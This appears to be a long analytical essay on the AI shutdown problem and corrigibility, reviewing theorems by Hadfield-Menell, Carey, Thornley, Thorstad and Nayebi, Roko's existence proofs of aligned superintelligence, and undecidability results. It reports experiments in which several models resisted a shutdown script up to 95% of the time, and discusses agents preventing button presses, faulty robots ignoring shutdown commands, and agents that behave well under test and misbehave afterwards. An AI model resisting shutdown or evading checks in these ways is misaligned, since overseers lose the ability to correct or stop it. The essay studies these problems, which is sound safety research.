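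Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −20 otherwise. Acting without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the robot waits for the person to decide, and the person always chooses correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

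If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e, or 7 − 13e. This is more than 1 only if e is less than 6/13, or about 46%. Waiting does worse than acting without asking only when the person stops a good action, because approving a bad action is no worse than the robot acting without asking.

When the robot is more confident, an error rate far below 46% is enough to make it act without asking. If it is 99% sure the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it acts without asking at an error rate of 2%. If it is certain the action is good, it does so whenever there is any chance that the person would stop it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that when people are not fully rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

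A robot is sometimes right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also show that designers shouldn't make a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is less confident than its evidence warrants is less useful. Their model assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

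### When the robot's model is wrong

The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person's values are well founded. If a programming error makes the robot count the −20 as +20, it thinks the action is worth either 10 or 20, so nothing the person does can convince it that the action is harmful. If it also thinks the person sometimes makes mistakes, it will act without asking.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) builds several games around this kind of error. In one, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error and thinks the −50 is +54, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. These errors lose 50 in 5% of all games, an average of 2.5 per game. No game can yield more than 2, so the average result is negative however the person plays. Adding a shutdown command doesn't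 help, because the faulty robot ignores it.

If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, the person can achieve an average of 0.9 by recommending the safe action and shutting down any robot that does something else. But a faulty robot may avoid the situations in which the command works, if it can. A simple version of utility indifference prevents this when avoiding those situations slightly lowers the robot's utility, but fails when avoiding them slightly raises it.

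Carey doesn't conclude that shutdown is impossible, and recommends a small shutdown module that people can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is full of errors. The module resembles the wrapper around a self-modifying core, but Carey also wants the robot to have some incentive to keep it.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves more general results, which don't assume that the agent maximises a utility function. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause a press. Say the chances of a press are then 50%, 10% and 90%. The First Theorem has six premises:

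- **Option Set Independence.** Whether the agent prefers X to Y doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- **Transitivity.** The agent's preferences are transitive, as Arrow's theorem requires of a group ranking.
- **Better Chances.** The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a correspondingly lower chance of Y.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it doesn't care about moving probability from one to the other.
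- **Backward Induction.** The agent thinks at least one step ahead, by predicting what it would choose next.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** The agent cares about what happens, but not about whether it tried to manipulate the button along the way.

Suppose the agent prefers the outcome it expects if the shutdown button is not pressed to the one it expects if the button is pressed. Trying to prevent a press raises the chance of the outcome it prefers from 50% to 90%, so it reliably tries to prevent one. If it has the opposite preference, it reliably tries to cause a press.

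This argument doesn't apply to an agent with no preference either way, but the Second Theorem shows that a useful agent will rarely lack a preference. The theorem adds the premise of Completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 3 in a long run to 3 in a short one. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one.

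The Third Theorem shows that any agent with a little patience will accept some loss today as part of a plan that avoids shutdown later, so the losses involved in interfering with the button may not deter it. Suppose an agent would give up one fact today to discover two more the day after tomorrow. If it prefers 5, 5 and 5 facts over three days to 5, 5 and then shutdown, it must also prefer 4, 5 and 7 to 5, 5 and shutdown. More patient agents accept larger losses, though they may still leave the button alone if interfering would mean losing even more.

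Thornley intends the theorems as a guide for designers, who must make sure that an agent violates at least one premise. Some premises are poor candidates. For instance, an agent that violated Backward Induction couldn't think even one step ahead.

### Agents that respond to requests

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to dropping it, but still drop it when its owner asks. A request can affect an agent by giving it evidence that carrying on would be harmful, as in the off-switch game. It can also affect an agent that respects people's wishes, because such an agent will care whether it defied a request, and that concern violates the last of the six premises.

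The first point holds only if the agent can learn from the request, and Carey's faulty robots can't. On the second, Thornley doubts that training could make an agent's aversion to manipulating the button general and strong enough to rely on. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of doing everything we want without being so indifferent to us that it causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That seems right about many agents, but the button is meant for cases in which an agent's goals have gone badly wrong.

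Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about what agents learn. If a reward function favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces a function that favours staying on, provided the agent is patient enough. With many such states, most of the reward functions that fit the training data will favour staying on, so if the agent is equally likely to learn any of them, it will probably resist shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely, because models generalise. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake.

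Experiments on models from 2025 partly support each side. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, the three models tested stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply.

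The resistance may therefore have been mostly confusion about conflicting instructions, and none of the tasks involved a catastrophe. Newer work covers more situations. *ShutdownMod* (2026) shows how to turn any run of an agent into a shutdown test, and *SurvAIval* (2026) measures self-preservation in agents that use tools over many turns.

### An agent with gaps in its preferences

Thornley's own proposal is to drop Completeness. Someone may be unable to rank a career in music against one in law, and still be unable to if law paid an extra $100 a year. This is a gap in their preferences rather than indifference, because an indifferent person would prefer law once it paid $100 more.

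Thornley's agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length. The fact-finding agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 when both runs are short or both are long, but all 36 pairs of a short run and a long run would be gaps, so it would have no reason to make a long run more likely.

Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, tested a version of this in 2026. Their agents moved around small grids collecting coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. According to Thorstad's account, training rewarded them for varying the length of their runs and for collecting as many coins as possible given each run's length. They learned to do both almost perfectly. But an agent that chooses evenly between two available lengths delays its own shutdown half the time, so removing the preference for a longer run is not enough to stop an agent from pressing the button.

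Thorstad objects that such agents perform badly. Suppose a short run yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100. An ordinary agent chooses the long run and collects 100, while one that chooses each length half the time collects 50.5 on average. Both score perfectly on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because each collects all the coins it can in the time it has. Thorstad adds that the loss can be arbitrarily large. This is true of the number of coins, but with two run lengths the agent still averages at least half of what it could have collected. The loss is also partly intended, because people who want the other coins can extend the run themselves.

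*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon, combines gaps in preferences with the uncertainty of the off-switch game. Non-Archimedean utilities express strict priorities, where no amount of a less important good makes up for losing a more important one. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that this solution works only if the surrounding infrastructure can cope when the agent stops. Soares and colleagues note that stopping heavy machinery immediately may endanger people nearby.

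### Nayebi's ranked objectives

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves a negative result and a positive one. The negative result concerns agents that maximise a single reward in environments where switching off earns nothing from then on, one action replaces all later rewards with something more than twice as large, and some catastrophic states earn a positive reward. In these environments, an agent that expects to earn anything by continuing won't switch itself off. It will also replace its rewards if it can, and go through a catastrophic state to reach a large enough reward.

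The positive result uses five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Propose each action and wait for approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of its scores on five objectives. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. Waiting scores +1 on the first objective, while acting without approval scores −1. Truthfulness (weight 4) and the task (weight 1) score between −1 and +1, and the other two score between −1 and 0. An agent that waits never disables the switch, so it loses nothing on that objective (weight 5). Even if it does as badly as possible on everything else, it gets 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. An agent that acts without approval but is otherwise perfect gets −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. So waiting always scores higher, whether or not the person is rational and however confident the agent is.

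This is a constructive existence proof, but the first objective directly rewards waiting, which builds in much of the conclusion. The weighted sum is still a single reward, so separating the objectives isn't what avoids the negative result. It matters more that the objectives reward the right behaviour and that every reward stays within fixed bounds, which excludes the action that replaces them.

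The agent also has to ask permission for everything. Carey objects to a similar rule, under which a robot defers whenever it is indifferent, because the rule would defeat the purpose of giving the robot autonomy. A corrigible agent can still do harm if the person approves everything. Nayebi uses a theorem from *Human Control* to show that people benefit, or at least don't lose, if they switch the agent off whenever acting looks worse than stopping, as long as stopping isn't harmful on average.

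Real agents learn their objectives imperfectly. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the probability of a violation is at most a constant times the total error. With the weights above and an impact score of either 0 or −1, the constant is 7/3, so a total error of 0.003 gives a probability of at most 0.7%. The proof needs a limit on the error in every possible case, although the paper's abstract refers to mean squared error. A model that is accurate on average but has Carey's sign error in one rare situation doesn't meet this condition.

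The guarantee for a series of decisions is much weaker. It requires the agent to discount the future, so that each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. Nayebi gives 1/3 as the upper limit on γ in one case, but the weights must also stay in order, and the conditions can hold together only if γ is below 1/10. A reward two steps away then counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. The proof therefore covers only extremely impatient agents, and Thornley's Third Theorem links patience to interference with the button. The bound on violations also multiplies the error by more than a billion over ten steps. Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards of more patient agents, but this would also shrink the gaps between scores that the proof relies on.

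### Checking an agent that someone has altered

An adversary could overwrite the five objectives. Nayebi proves, by reduction from the halting problem, that no algorithm can decide, for every altered agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility.

Checking whether an agent is safe becomes possible when the number of steps is limited. Nayebi's method simulates the agent many times up to the limit, adds noise to the results to protect private data, and reports the agent as safe if the estimated rate of violations is below one quarter. But the paper defines a safe agent as one that never commits a violation within the limit, and an agent that commits one in 10% of runs would usually pass. A stricter test could use the 3/n rule to establish that the rate of violations is low.

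Showing that the rate is exactly zero is harder. An agent could pick random values for the variables in a logical formula and misbehave only if those values make the formula false. A fast test for a rate of zero would then also be a fast method for recognising tautologies, and probably no such method exists. An adversary can also program the agent to wait until the limit has passed before misbehaving.

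## Proofs that an aligned superintelligence exists, without building one

Nayebi's positive theorem is constructive, since anyone can write down the five objectives and their weights. In 2024 a writer who posts on the forum LessWrong as Roko tried to prove something more ambitious without a construction. Roko wrote the essay, *A Nonconstructive Existence Proof of Aligned Superintelligence*, for people who think aligned superintelligence is impossible in principle. Ellen and Landry hold roughly this view, and one of its defenders, in a discussion under *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks such a system could be robustly safe.

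### The lookup table

Roko's exchanges with critics allow the following reconstruction of the argument:

1. People could bring about only finitely many states of the world. For each of these states, some list of instructions would produce it, and the list has at most as many bits as there are neurons in all the human brains on Earth.
2. We have a ranking of these states. Since there are finitely many, at least one of them is the best.
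3. By definition, a group of human advisers could bring about the best state by giving the right instructions.
4. A machine can give the same instructions. It only needs a lookup table, which lists an output for each possible input, and a finite circuit can implement any such table.
5. So some machine would bring about the best state that people could. This machine is an aligned superintelligence.

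"Aligned" here means acting as the given ranking requires.

In a toy example, the machine has to do very little. A village council gives one of three orders about its dam on each of two days, so it can bring about at most nine outcomes. If the best outcome follows from the orders "open halfway" and then "close", a program that prints those two orders would achieve it. If the right order for the second day depends on whether it has rained, the program needs a table with one row for rain and one for no rain.

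Step 4 is the most secure part of the argument. One critic objected that nobody knows whether the universe is computable. Roko replied that physics limits how much information fits into a finite region, but admitted not knowing what would follow if unlimited computation were possible. That uncertainty doesn't matter much, because the machine only has to copy a finite set of outputs, not compute the universe.

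In this argument, the outputs are chosen by their consequences, as if with hindsight. Someone with no medical training could in principle dictate the formula of a drug that cures Alzheimer's disease, just as anyone could write down next week's winning lottery numbers. If a short enough formula exists, the table can contain it. The table's results might therefore far exceed what any real group of people would achieve, although the proof doesn't help anyone find the table.

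A commenter sketched a constructive version. A superintelligence predicts how a representative sample of people would judge each outcome after learning more, then plans for the outcome that scores best after a penalty for uncertainty. But the first step is to build a superintelligence that models people and the world extremely accurately. Roko also thought the search would be dangerous, and compared it to hiring a childminder by searching through every arrangement of matter that would fit in a two-metre cube, instead of choosing the best of 20 local candidates, which would be fine.

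### Is the table a superintelligence?

Step 5 is much weaker than the others. Nobody would call the two-line program for the dam intelligent, even though it achieves the best outcome the council could. One critic parodied the step by supposing that we achieve the best outcome by some method, calling that method a superintelligence, and concluding that a superintelligence can achieve the best outcome. Roko replied that any process that achieves the best possible outcome for you is a superintelligence, and asked what other property it could need. The critic answered that it must be more intelligent than any human, in some reasonable sense of "intelligent".

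The critic is right. Sceptics believe that any system with that kind of intelligence will lead to disaster. If they are right, the best future people could bring about may be one without superintelligence, and the table would reach it partly by never helping anyone build a superintelligence. The proof and the sceptics' claim could then both be true.

We can partly repair the argument. If the world is deterministic, the table will receive only one sequence of inputs on the way to the best state. Its other rows don't affect what happens, so we can fill them with anything, including correct answers to every scientific question that people could have asked but didn't. This table would have outperformed any human on those questions, and the world still reaches the same state.

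The repaired table meets a definition of superintelligence that depends only on how a system would respond if asked. But many people would require more than the right responses. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used a similar table to argue that a machine could converse like a person without being intelligent at all. The repair also avoids the danger by ensuring that nobody ever uses the extra abilities, whereas people hope to use a superintelligence's abilities.

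The table would also be too large to build if it reacted to more than a small amount of input. Roko's limit on the length of the instructions is about 86 billion gigabytes, which could be stored. But each extra bit of input doubles the number of rows, so a table that reacts to even 300 bits is far too large. A practical machine would have to calculate its outputs, and the proof doesn't describe how to do that.

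### States, histories and side effects

Another critic objected that people want certain things to stay true indefinitely, such as a low risk of catastrophe, rather than the world reaching a particular state and stopping there. Roko replied that the same argument works for processes.

Over a limited period, a best possible history exists. If the world has S distinguishable states and we consider T moments, there are at most Sᵀ possible histories, so one of them must be the best. With an unlimited future, there may be no best history. For example, if we can hold one celebration, and holding it in year n is worth 1 − 1/n, waiting another year is always slightly better, so no plan is best. But we could still choose a history whose value is as close as we like to the upper limit, so this objection does little to weaken the argument.

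The critic also suggested that disasters might be unlikely only in a world without superintelligence. Roko answered that if people could avoid the danger, a machine could too, because a machine that outperforms ten billion people at everything must also be better than they are at refraining from AI research. The critic doubted that a system which permanently held itself back would still be a superintelligence, so the dispute returned to the definition of superintelligence.

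Another problem is that a physical computer takes time and gives off heat, so the world in which it gives the instructions is not exactly the same as the one in which people give them. Roko replied that the table is a mathematical object with no physical footprint, and that a practical approximation would be faster than a team of human advisers and give off less heat. This answer is good enough for most purposes, but a proof about a machine with no side effects can't refute Ellen and Landry's argument, which is about the side effects of machines that maintain themselves.

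One could instead compare every machine that would fit in a particular building by the world each would produce. There are finitely many distinguishable machines, so one must be the best even counting side effects, but it might still be terrible. Roko's original argument avoids this problem by comparing the machine with people, who can at least choose not to make things worse. That comparison no longer guarantees a good result once the machine has effects that people don't have.

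Step 2 assumes that there is a ranking. When a critic pointed out that human preferences may be incoherent, Roko replied that this isn't an alignment problem, because alignment means turning a given ranking into actions. That is a consistent use of the word. The argument also still works if the ranking has gaps but no cycles, because a finite set of states then has at least one to which no other is preferred. But if the ranking has a cycle, like the majority preferences of Ann, Ben and Cara, there may be no such state.

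### Replacing people one at a time

In a second argument, *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, Roko replaces the lookup table with copies of people. In an ordinary Turing test, a questioner converses with a machine and a human and tries to tell which is which. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) had already connected the test with alignment. It calls a machine "behaviorally aligned" if it behaves indistinguishably from a human, and treats value alignment as a special case, since moral behaviour is only part of human behaviour. Roko extends the idea from one machine to a whole government.

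The argument assumes that for every human there is a machine whose output no detector can statistically tell apart from that human's, which is a strong form of the Turing test. The detector can include both people and machines, but it can use no more than 10³⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). It compares many copies of the human with many copies of the machine over, say, a year of life, with some starting out sleepy, distracted or slightly tipsy. Roko thinks such machines are possible because the brain is a computer, so other hardware could compute the same function.

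The proof goes as follows:

1. Make the most accurate possible copy of everyone who has any formal or informal control over the world.
2. Replace the person at the top, such as the US president, with their copy.
3. If this made a statistically detectable difference to the world, the rest of the world would be a detector that could tell the person from the copy. By assumption, no such detector exists.
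4. Replace the next person, and continue until the copies have replaced everyone. No replacement makes a detectable difference, so a world run by copies has the same distribution of outcomes as one run by people.

Roko adds that nobody would have to be replaced. We could give the copies information about the world and carry out their decisions, for instance with robotic soldiers and police. But in the proof, the copies take people's places without anyone noticing, and citizens might react very differently to a robotic police force.

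Commenters on *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* objected that an AI might act like a human during a test and pursue its own goals later. One compared such an AI to a con artist who passes a "trustworthy bank teller test" and then robs the bank. Roko replied that this AI isn't a copy of a human, since it behaves differently from one in some circumstances. In this argument, passing the test is a mathematical property, like having a certain centre of mass, and nobody has to run the test.

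This works as a defence of the existence proof, but it makes the assumption much harder to confirm, because two systems can behave identically in every test and differently elsewhere, as Santos-Grueiro's grid agents nearly did. Roko suggests choosing the smallest model that imitates a person, to exclude exotic behaviour. That might help, but the smallest model that fits a finite record of someone's behaviour could still be wrong about situations the record doesn't cover.

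### Small differences add up

The proof has a gap in step 4, because many undetectable differences can add up to a large one. If each replacement changes the probability of some event by at most ε, N replacements can change it by as much as N × ε. To keep the total below 1% with 8 billion people, ε must be at most about one in a trillion.

In an election with two candidates and 100 million voters, each equally likely to vote for either, both candidates have the same chance of winning. Suppose we replace the voters, one at a time, with copies that choose the first candidate with probability 50.1%. It would take millions of elections to detect this bias in a single copy, and no single replacement changes the first candidate's chance of winning by as much as one in ten million. But once we have replaced all the voters, the first candidate leads by 200,000 votes on average, while chance typically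 moves the lead by only about 10,000, so the first candidate is almost certain to win.

One commenter raised a similar worry about unexpected group behaviour, comparing it to a sandpile that collapses when one more grain is added. Roko replied that if each copy has the same distribution of outputs as the original, the groups will too, like piles of sand from the same well-mixed batch. This is true if the distributions are exactly the same and the groups interact in the same way, but it fails if the copies share a slight bias, which seems quite likely if one method produced them all. If the errors were independent and in random directions, they would partly cancel, and a difference of about one in ten million per replacement might be small enough.

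### The limit on the detector

To detect differences that small, the strong Turing test would need many observations of both situations, and a difference ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many. The following table shows what a budget of 10³⁵ operations allows, for an event with roughly even odds and a total change of at most 1%. It uses a common but very rough estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for a brain.

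| Number of replacements | Largest allowable change from each | Observations needed to detect it | Budget for each observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 40 years of one brain |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 21 minutes of one brain |
| 8 billion | About 1 in a trillion | 5 × 10²⁴ | 20 microseconds of one brain |

In Roko's proof, the detector is the rest of the world. Even in the first row, the budget for each observation is only enough to run 8 billion brains for about a sixth of a second. So the copies could pass the strong Turing test and still collectively change the outcome considerably.

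*Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* also gives two different limits, 10³⁵ operations on the Effective Altruism Forum and 10³⁰ on LessWrong. By the same rough estimate, all the brains on Earth perform 10³⁵ operations in about 400 years, but 10³⁰ in 35 hours. Under the lower limit, the rest of the world is not allowed as a detector for longer than that, even if we run it only once.

Roko accepts that a detector containing the entire world may be more than is needed, and suggests using a local test around each person instead. This would take much less computation, but it would still have to detect differences of about one in a trillion. Observing one brain for a year 5 × 10²⁴ times would take more than 10⁴⁷ operations.

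The simplest repair is to assume that the copies are perfect. Then no number of replacements makes any difference, and the proof needs no limit on the detector. But perfect copies are a much stronger assumption than copies that pass a difficult test. One commenter put the chance of an AI passing even the 10³⁰ version below 1%. Roko argues that we must either accept that aligned AI is possible or believe that no AI can pass the strong Turing test, but AI systems could also pass the test and still produce a noticeably different world.

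### Matching human government

Even with perfect copies, the proof's value depends on the definition of "aligned", and Roko gives two. Under the first, an AI is aligned if it produces the same distribution of outcomes as continuing the current system of human government would.

This guarantees very little safety. If human governments have a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war this century, so does the aligned AI. A commenter pointed out that human institutions already suffer from dictatorship, corruption and other forms of misalignment. Roko replied that it would be a great achievement to guarantee an outcome as good as the one we would get without AI. But the definition doesn't quite guarantee this, because current governments allow companies to develop AI. If people would eventually let someone build a dangerous superintelligence, their copies would too.

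The second definition is more ambitious. Given a utility function U, which scores outcomes, an AI is aligned with U if it scores as well as the best possible human team of up to 10 billion people, using roughly the resources that Earth has now. The team can include any humans who could naturally exist, so it could have millions of brilliant and conscientious scientists. As before, the proof replaces the team's members with copies.

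This team could plausibly score far higher on U than any existing government. The same would be true if U rewarded cruelty, so someone still has to choose the right U. The result also requires the copies to be perfect, or their differences to be small enough not to accumulate.

Whether the team is a superintelligence again depends on the definition. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives some support for counting it as one, since a preliminary look at the evidence suggests that groups often outperform individuals of similar average intelligence. By that standard, large organisations are already superintelligent in some ways. But the critic of Roko's first argument required a superintelligence to beat 10 billion people by a wide margin, and a perfect copy of 10 billion people can only match them.

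Running the copies a thousand times faster would make them more capable, since the team could do a thousand years of thinking in a year. But the copies would then be easy to distinguish from people, so the proof would no longer cover them.

### Safety through inaction

Proving that a safe system exists is much easier if the system doesn't have to do anything. Arbital's *Safe but useless* suggests a rock as the ideal model of a maximally safe and minimally useful agent. The software equivalent is a program that never produces any output. If a judge function accepts silence as a response to every input, this program is aligned, and we can prove it without knowing anything about AI.

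Arbital also describes a system that only reports whether a statement can be proved from the standard axioms of set theory. We could very likely trust it, and it would be more useful than a rock, but nobody knows how to save the world by learning which statements are provable.

Doing nothing isn't always safe, though. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) gives the example of an agent driving a car on a highway. So the existence proof by inaction works only if the target permits inaction in every situation the system could face.

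A commenter on Roko's first argument proposed a stronger version. A superintelligence can choose whether to use its abilities, so it could refrain. If "aligned" means not making things notably worse, a superintelligence that refrains is aligned. Unlike the lookup table, it is a superintelligence in the sceptics' sense, because the argument starts with a system that has all the abilities they worry about.

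The argument assumes that superintelligence is possible, that at least one possible superintelligence would hold back, and that running it does no harm. Ellen and Landry would dispute the last assumption if the system had to maintain itself. The commenter worried that a system which disabled itself would stop being a superintelligence. That is true if it destroys its abilities, but not if it leaves them unused, just as a chess grandmaster who refuses to play is still a grandmaster. The argument makes it plausible that great capability and harmlessness can coexist, but the system might do nothing useful. Arbital sets a higher standard, under which a really safe agent is able to do anything and chooses to do what its programmer wants.

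Other researchers look for systems that do something useful while avoiding the worst actions. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) describes an AI that manufactures a few more paperclips or kills a few cancer cells, but otherwise does nothing disruptive. Low impact is hard to define because every action or inaction eventually changes the world in subtle and irreversible ways. The AI must also have enough impact to get something done.

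*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves a more precise result about an idealised agent. Part of the agent is an optimiser that considers many hypotheses about how the world works and gives more weight to simpler ones. Under some of these hypotheses, a certain kind of action brings an enormous penalty, −L. If the optimiser gives a weight of one in a million to the hypothesis that pressing a red button loses 10 million points, that hypothesis alone lowers the expected score of pressing it by 10 points. The optimiser isn't allowed to act if its expected score falls to −1 or below.

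The theorem is that, for any simple kind of action, the optimiser will never be the first to take it if L is large enough. The optimiser still chooses most of the agent's actions, so it is far from inactive. Nobody has to list the dangerous actions in advance. But the optimiser will also avoid being the first to do good things, such as trying a new kind of vaccine, and it could still repeat a harmful action that someone else has already taken.

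*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) proves that any policy, including one based on a language model, can be turned into a safe one. A policy is safe if, with high probability, it avoids leading society into a destructive state, from which no policy can achieve an expected future welfare of at least ω. The method allows an action only if its estimated total welfare is at least γω + U_max + α, where γ discounts future welfare, U_max is the most welfare society can get immediately, and α is a margin for error. Since immediate welfare can contribute at most U_max to the total, the expected future welfare must be at least ω.

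Suppose welfare is at most 1 each year and γ is 0.95, so the total can never exceed 20. If ω is 10 and α is 0.5, the policy allows actions with an estimated total of at least 11. If the model of society is so poor that α has to be 10, the threshold is 20.5, and no action can reach it. The paper acknowledges that with an inaccurate model the safe policy will eventually allow no actions at all. Inaction could be dangerous for a government in the middle of an epidemic.

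## Why the two kinds of result do not contradict each other

A proof that an aligned system exists does not contradict the theorems about verification. Alignment can be undecidable only if some programs are aligned, because otherwise the correct answer would be "not aligned" for every program.

### What an undecidability proof assumes

Rice's theorem applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack. If no program were aligned, an algorithm that always printed "not aligned" would always be correct, so alignment would be decidable. Anyone who proves that alignment is undecidable has therefore also shown that at least one program is aligned and at least one is not.

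Gumbau Mezquita builds this into the definition of alignment. Melo, Máximo and colleagues build it into the judge function in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of their paper on machines that halt. The judge must approve at least one output for every input and reject at least one output for some input. An aligned program is then easy to write. It goes through all possible outputs in order and returns the first one the judge approves. If the judge rejected every output for some input, no program would be aligned, so deciding whether a given program is aligned would be trivial.

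Undecidability also implies that there are infinitely many aligned programs. If there were only ten, an algorithm could decide whether any program is aligned by comparing it with a list of those ten. By the same argument, there are infinitely many misaligned programs. Pérez-Acle gives examples for the rule against performing a forbidden operation. For each number k, a program that publishes k and stops is safe, and a program that performs the forbidden operation and then publishes k is unsafe.

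But all the aligned programs might be useless. Suppose the only acceptable behaviour is to reply "no comment" to every input. Infinitely many programs do this, because we can keep adding pointless instructions to any one of them, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can identify them all. So undecidability implies that an aligned program exists, but not that an aligned superintelligence does. Only the version of the containment theorem restricted to superintelligent programs needs to assume that an aligned superintelligence exists.

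### Every test fails on some program

The undecidability theorems show that every test gets some program wrong, but which program it is can differ from test to test. There is no program that every test gets wrong, because either a test that always returns "safe" or one that always returns "unsafe" must be right about it, even if we don't know which.

Neither test gives us any reason to believe its result, so suppose we accept only proofs in a theory that includes arithmetic and proves nothing false. Every such theory fails to prove the safety of some safe program, but we can add that program's safety as an axiom without making the theory prove anything false. So every safe program can be proved safe in some such theory. The theorems don't settle whether people will ever have a good reason to accept the extra axiom, or whether we can establish the safety of a particular AI system.

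Finite computers follow the same pattern. Melo and colleagues point out that checking a finite computer takes a much bigger one, and checking that one takes a bigger one still. So each finite computer can be checked by some bigger one, but no finite computer can check them all.

Papers on AI sometimes switch between the two claims. Gumbau Mezquita's trilemma could mean that no single verifier works for every highly expressive system, which the proof supports, or that no verifier works for any such system. The paper's "Expressivity Invariant" is close to the second reading, since it states that if a system is general enough to be an AGI, no algorithm can certify its safety. Yet the paper also accepts that people can verify one fixed system at one moment.

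Yampolskiy argues for a much stronger conclusion overall, but notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove containment unsolvable "only for arbitrary programs".

### Existing, finding and recognising

Even if an aligned superintelligence is possible, people still have to find one and recognise it, which are separate problems. Someone who has forgotten a lock's combination knows that one exists and can check any guess at once, but may take days to find the right one. Someone picking mushrooms can easily find an edible one without being able to tell that it is edible.

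If some AI system can be proved both safe and capable, we can eventually find such a system. We go through every pair of a program and a proposed proof, and stop at the first pair in which the proof is valid and establishes both properties for the program. Undecidability doesn't prevent this, because we need to certify only one program. We do need a formal definition of "capable", or the search will probably return a program that does nothing.

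The trouble is how long this could take. If one candidate in 2ᵏ is safe and we pick candidates at random, we need 2ᵏ draws on average and a test for each. If each test takes a second, the search takes this long:

| k | Average number of draws | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 12 days |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 billion years |

The test also has to be more accurate when safe systems are rarer. Suppose one candidate in a million is safe, and a test approves all the safe candidates but also one in a thousand unsafe ones. Out of a million candidates, it will approve about a thousand unsafe systems and one safe one. For an approved system to be safe with 99% probability, the test can approve at most about one in 100 million unsafe systems. By the 3/n rule, we would have to try the test on about 300 million unsafe systems, and see it reject them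 all, to be confident that it was this accurate.

Developers don't choose systems at random. They can build a system together with a proof of its safety, instead of searching for either. If they do search, each bit of reliable information about where to look halves the search, so 40 bits would reduce 37 billion years to 12 days. But an existence proof may not supply any of this information. Roko's limit on the length of the instructions is about 7 × 10²⁰ bits, and k would equal that number if only one list of that length led to the best state of the world.

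### Shannon's codes

Engineers have sometimes used a nonconstructive proof as the starting point for a working system. Suppose a channel carries 1,000 bits a second and flips one bit in a hundred at random. If we send every bit three times and take a majority vote, the error rate falls to about three in 10,000, but we can send only 333 bits of message a second. More repetition would make errors rarer but slow the message further, so nearly perfect transmission by this method would be extremely slow.

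In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, a rate below which some code (a method of turning messages into blocks of bits and back) can make errors as rare as we like, and above which no code can. For example, a channel that carries 1,000 bits a second and flips each bit independently with a probability of 1% has a capacity of about 919 bits a second. The theorem contains both an existence proof and an impossibility proof, which are compatible because they concern different rates.

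Shannon's proof shows that a good code exists without identifying one. The average error rate of a large collection of codes is tiny, so at least one of them must have an error rate that low. According to *On the Origin of Polar Coding* (2015), coding theory began as an attempt to turn this result into something practical, and a satisfactory solution came only with turbo codes in the 1990s. Even then, a full proof was missing. *Polar Codes* (2013) gives the first explicit construction, for a broad class of channels, that provably comes within any distance ε of capacity while the block length and the work of constructing and decoding the code grow only polynomially in 1/ε.

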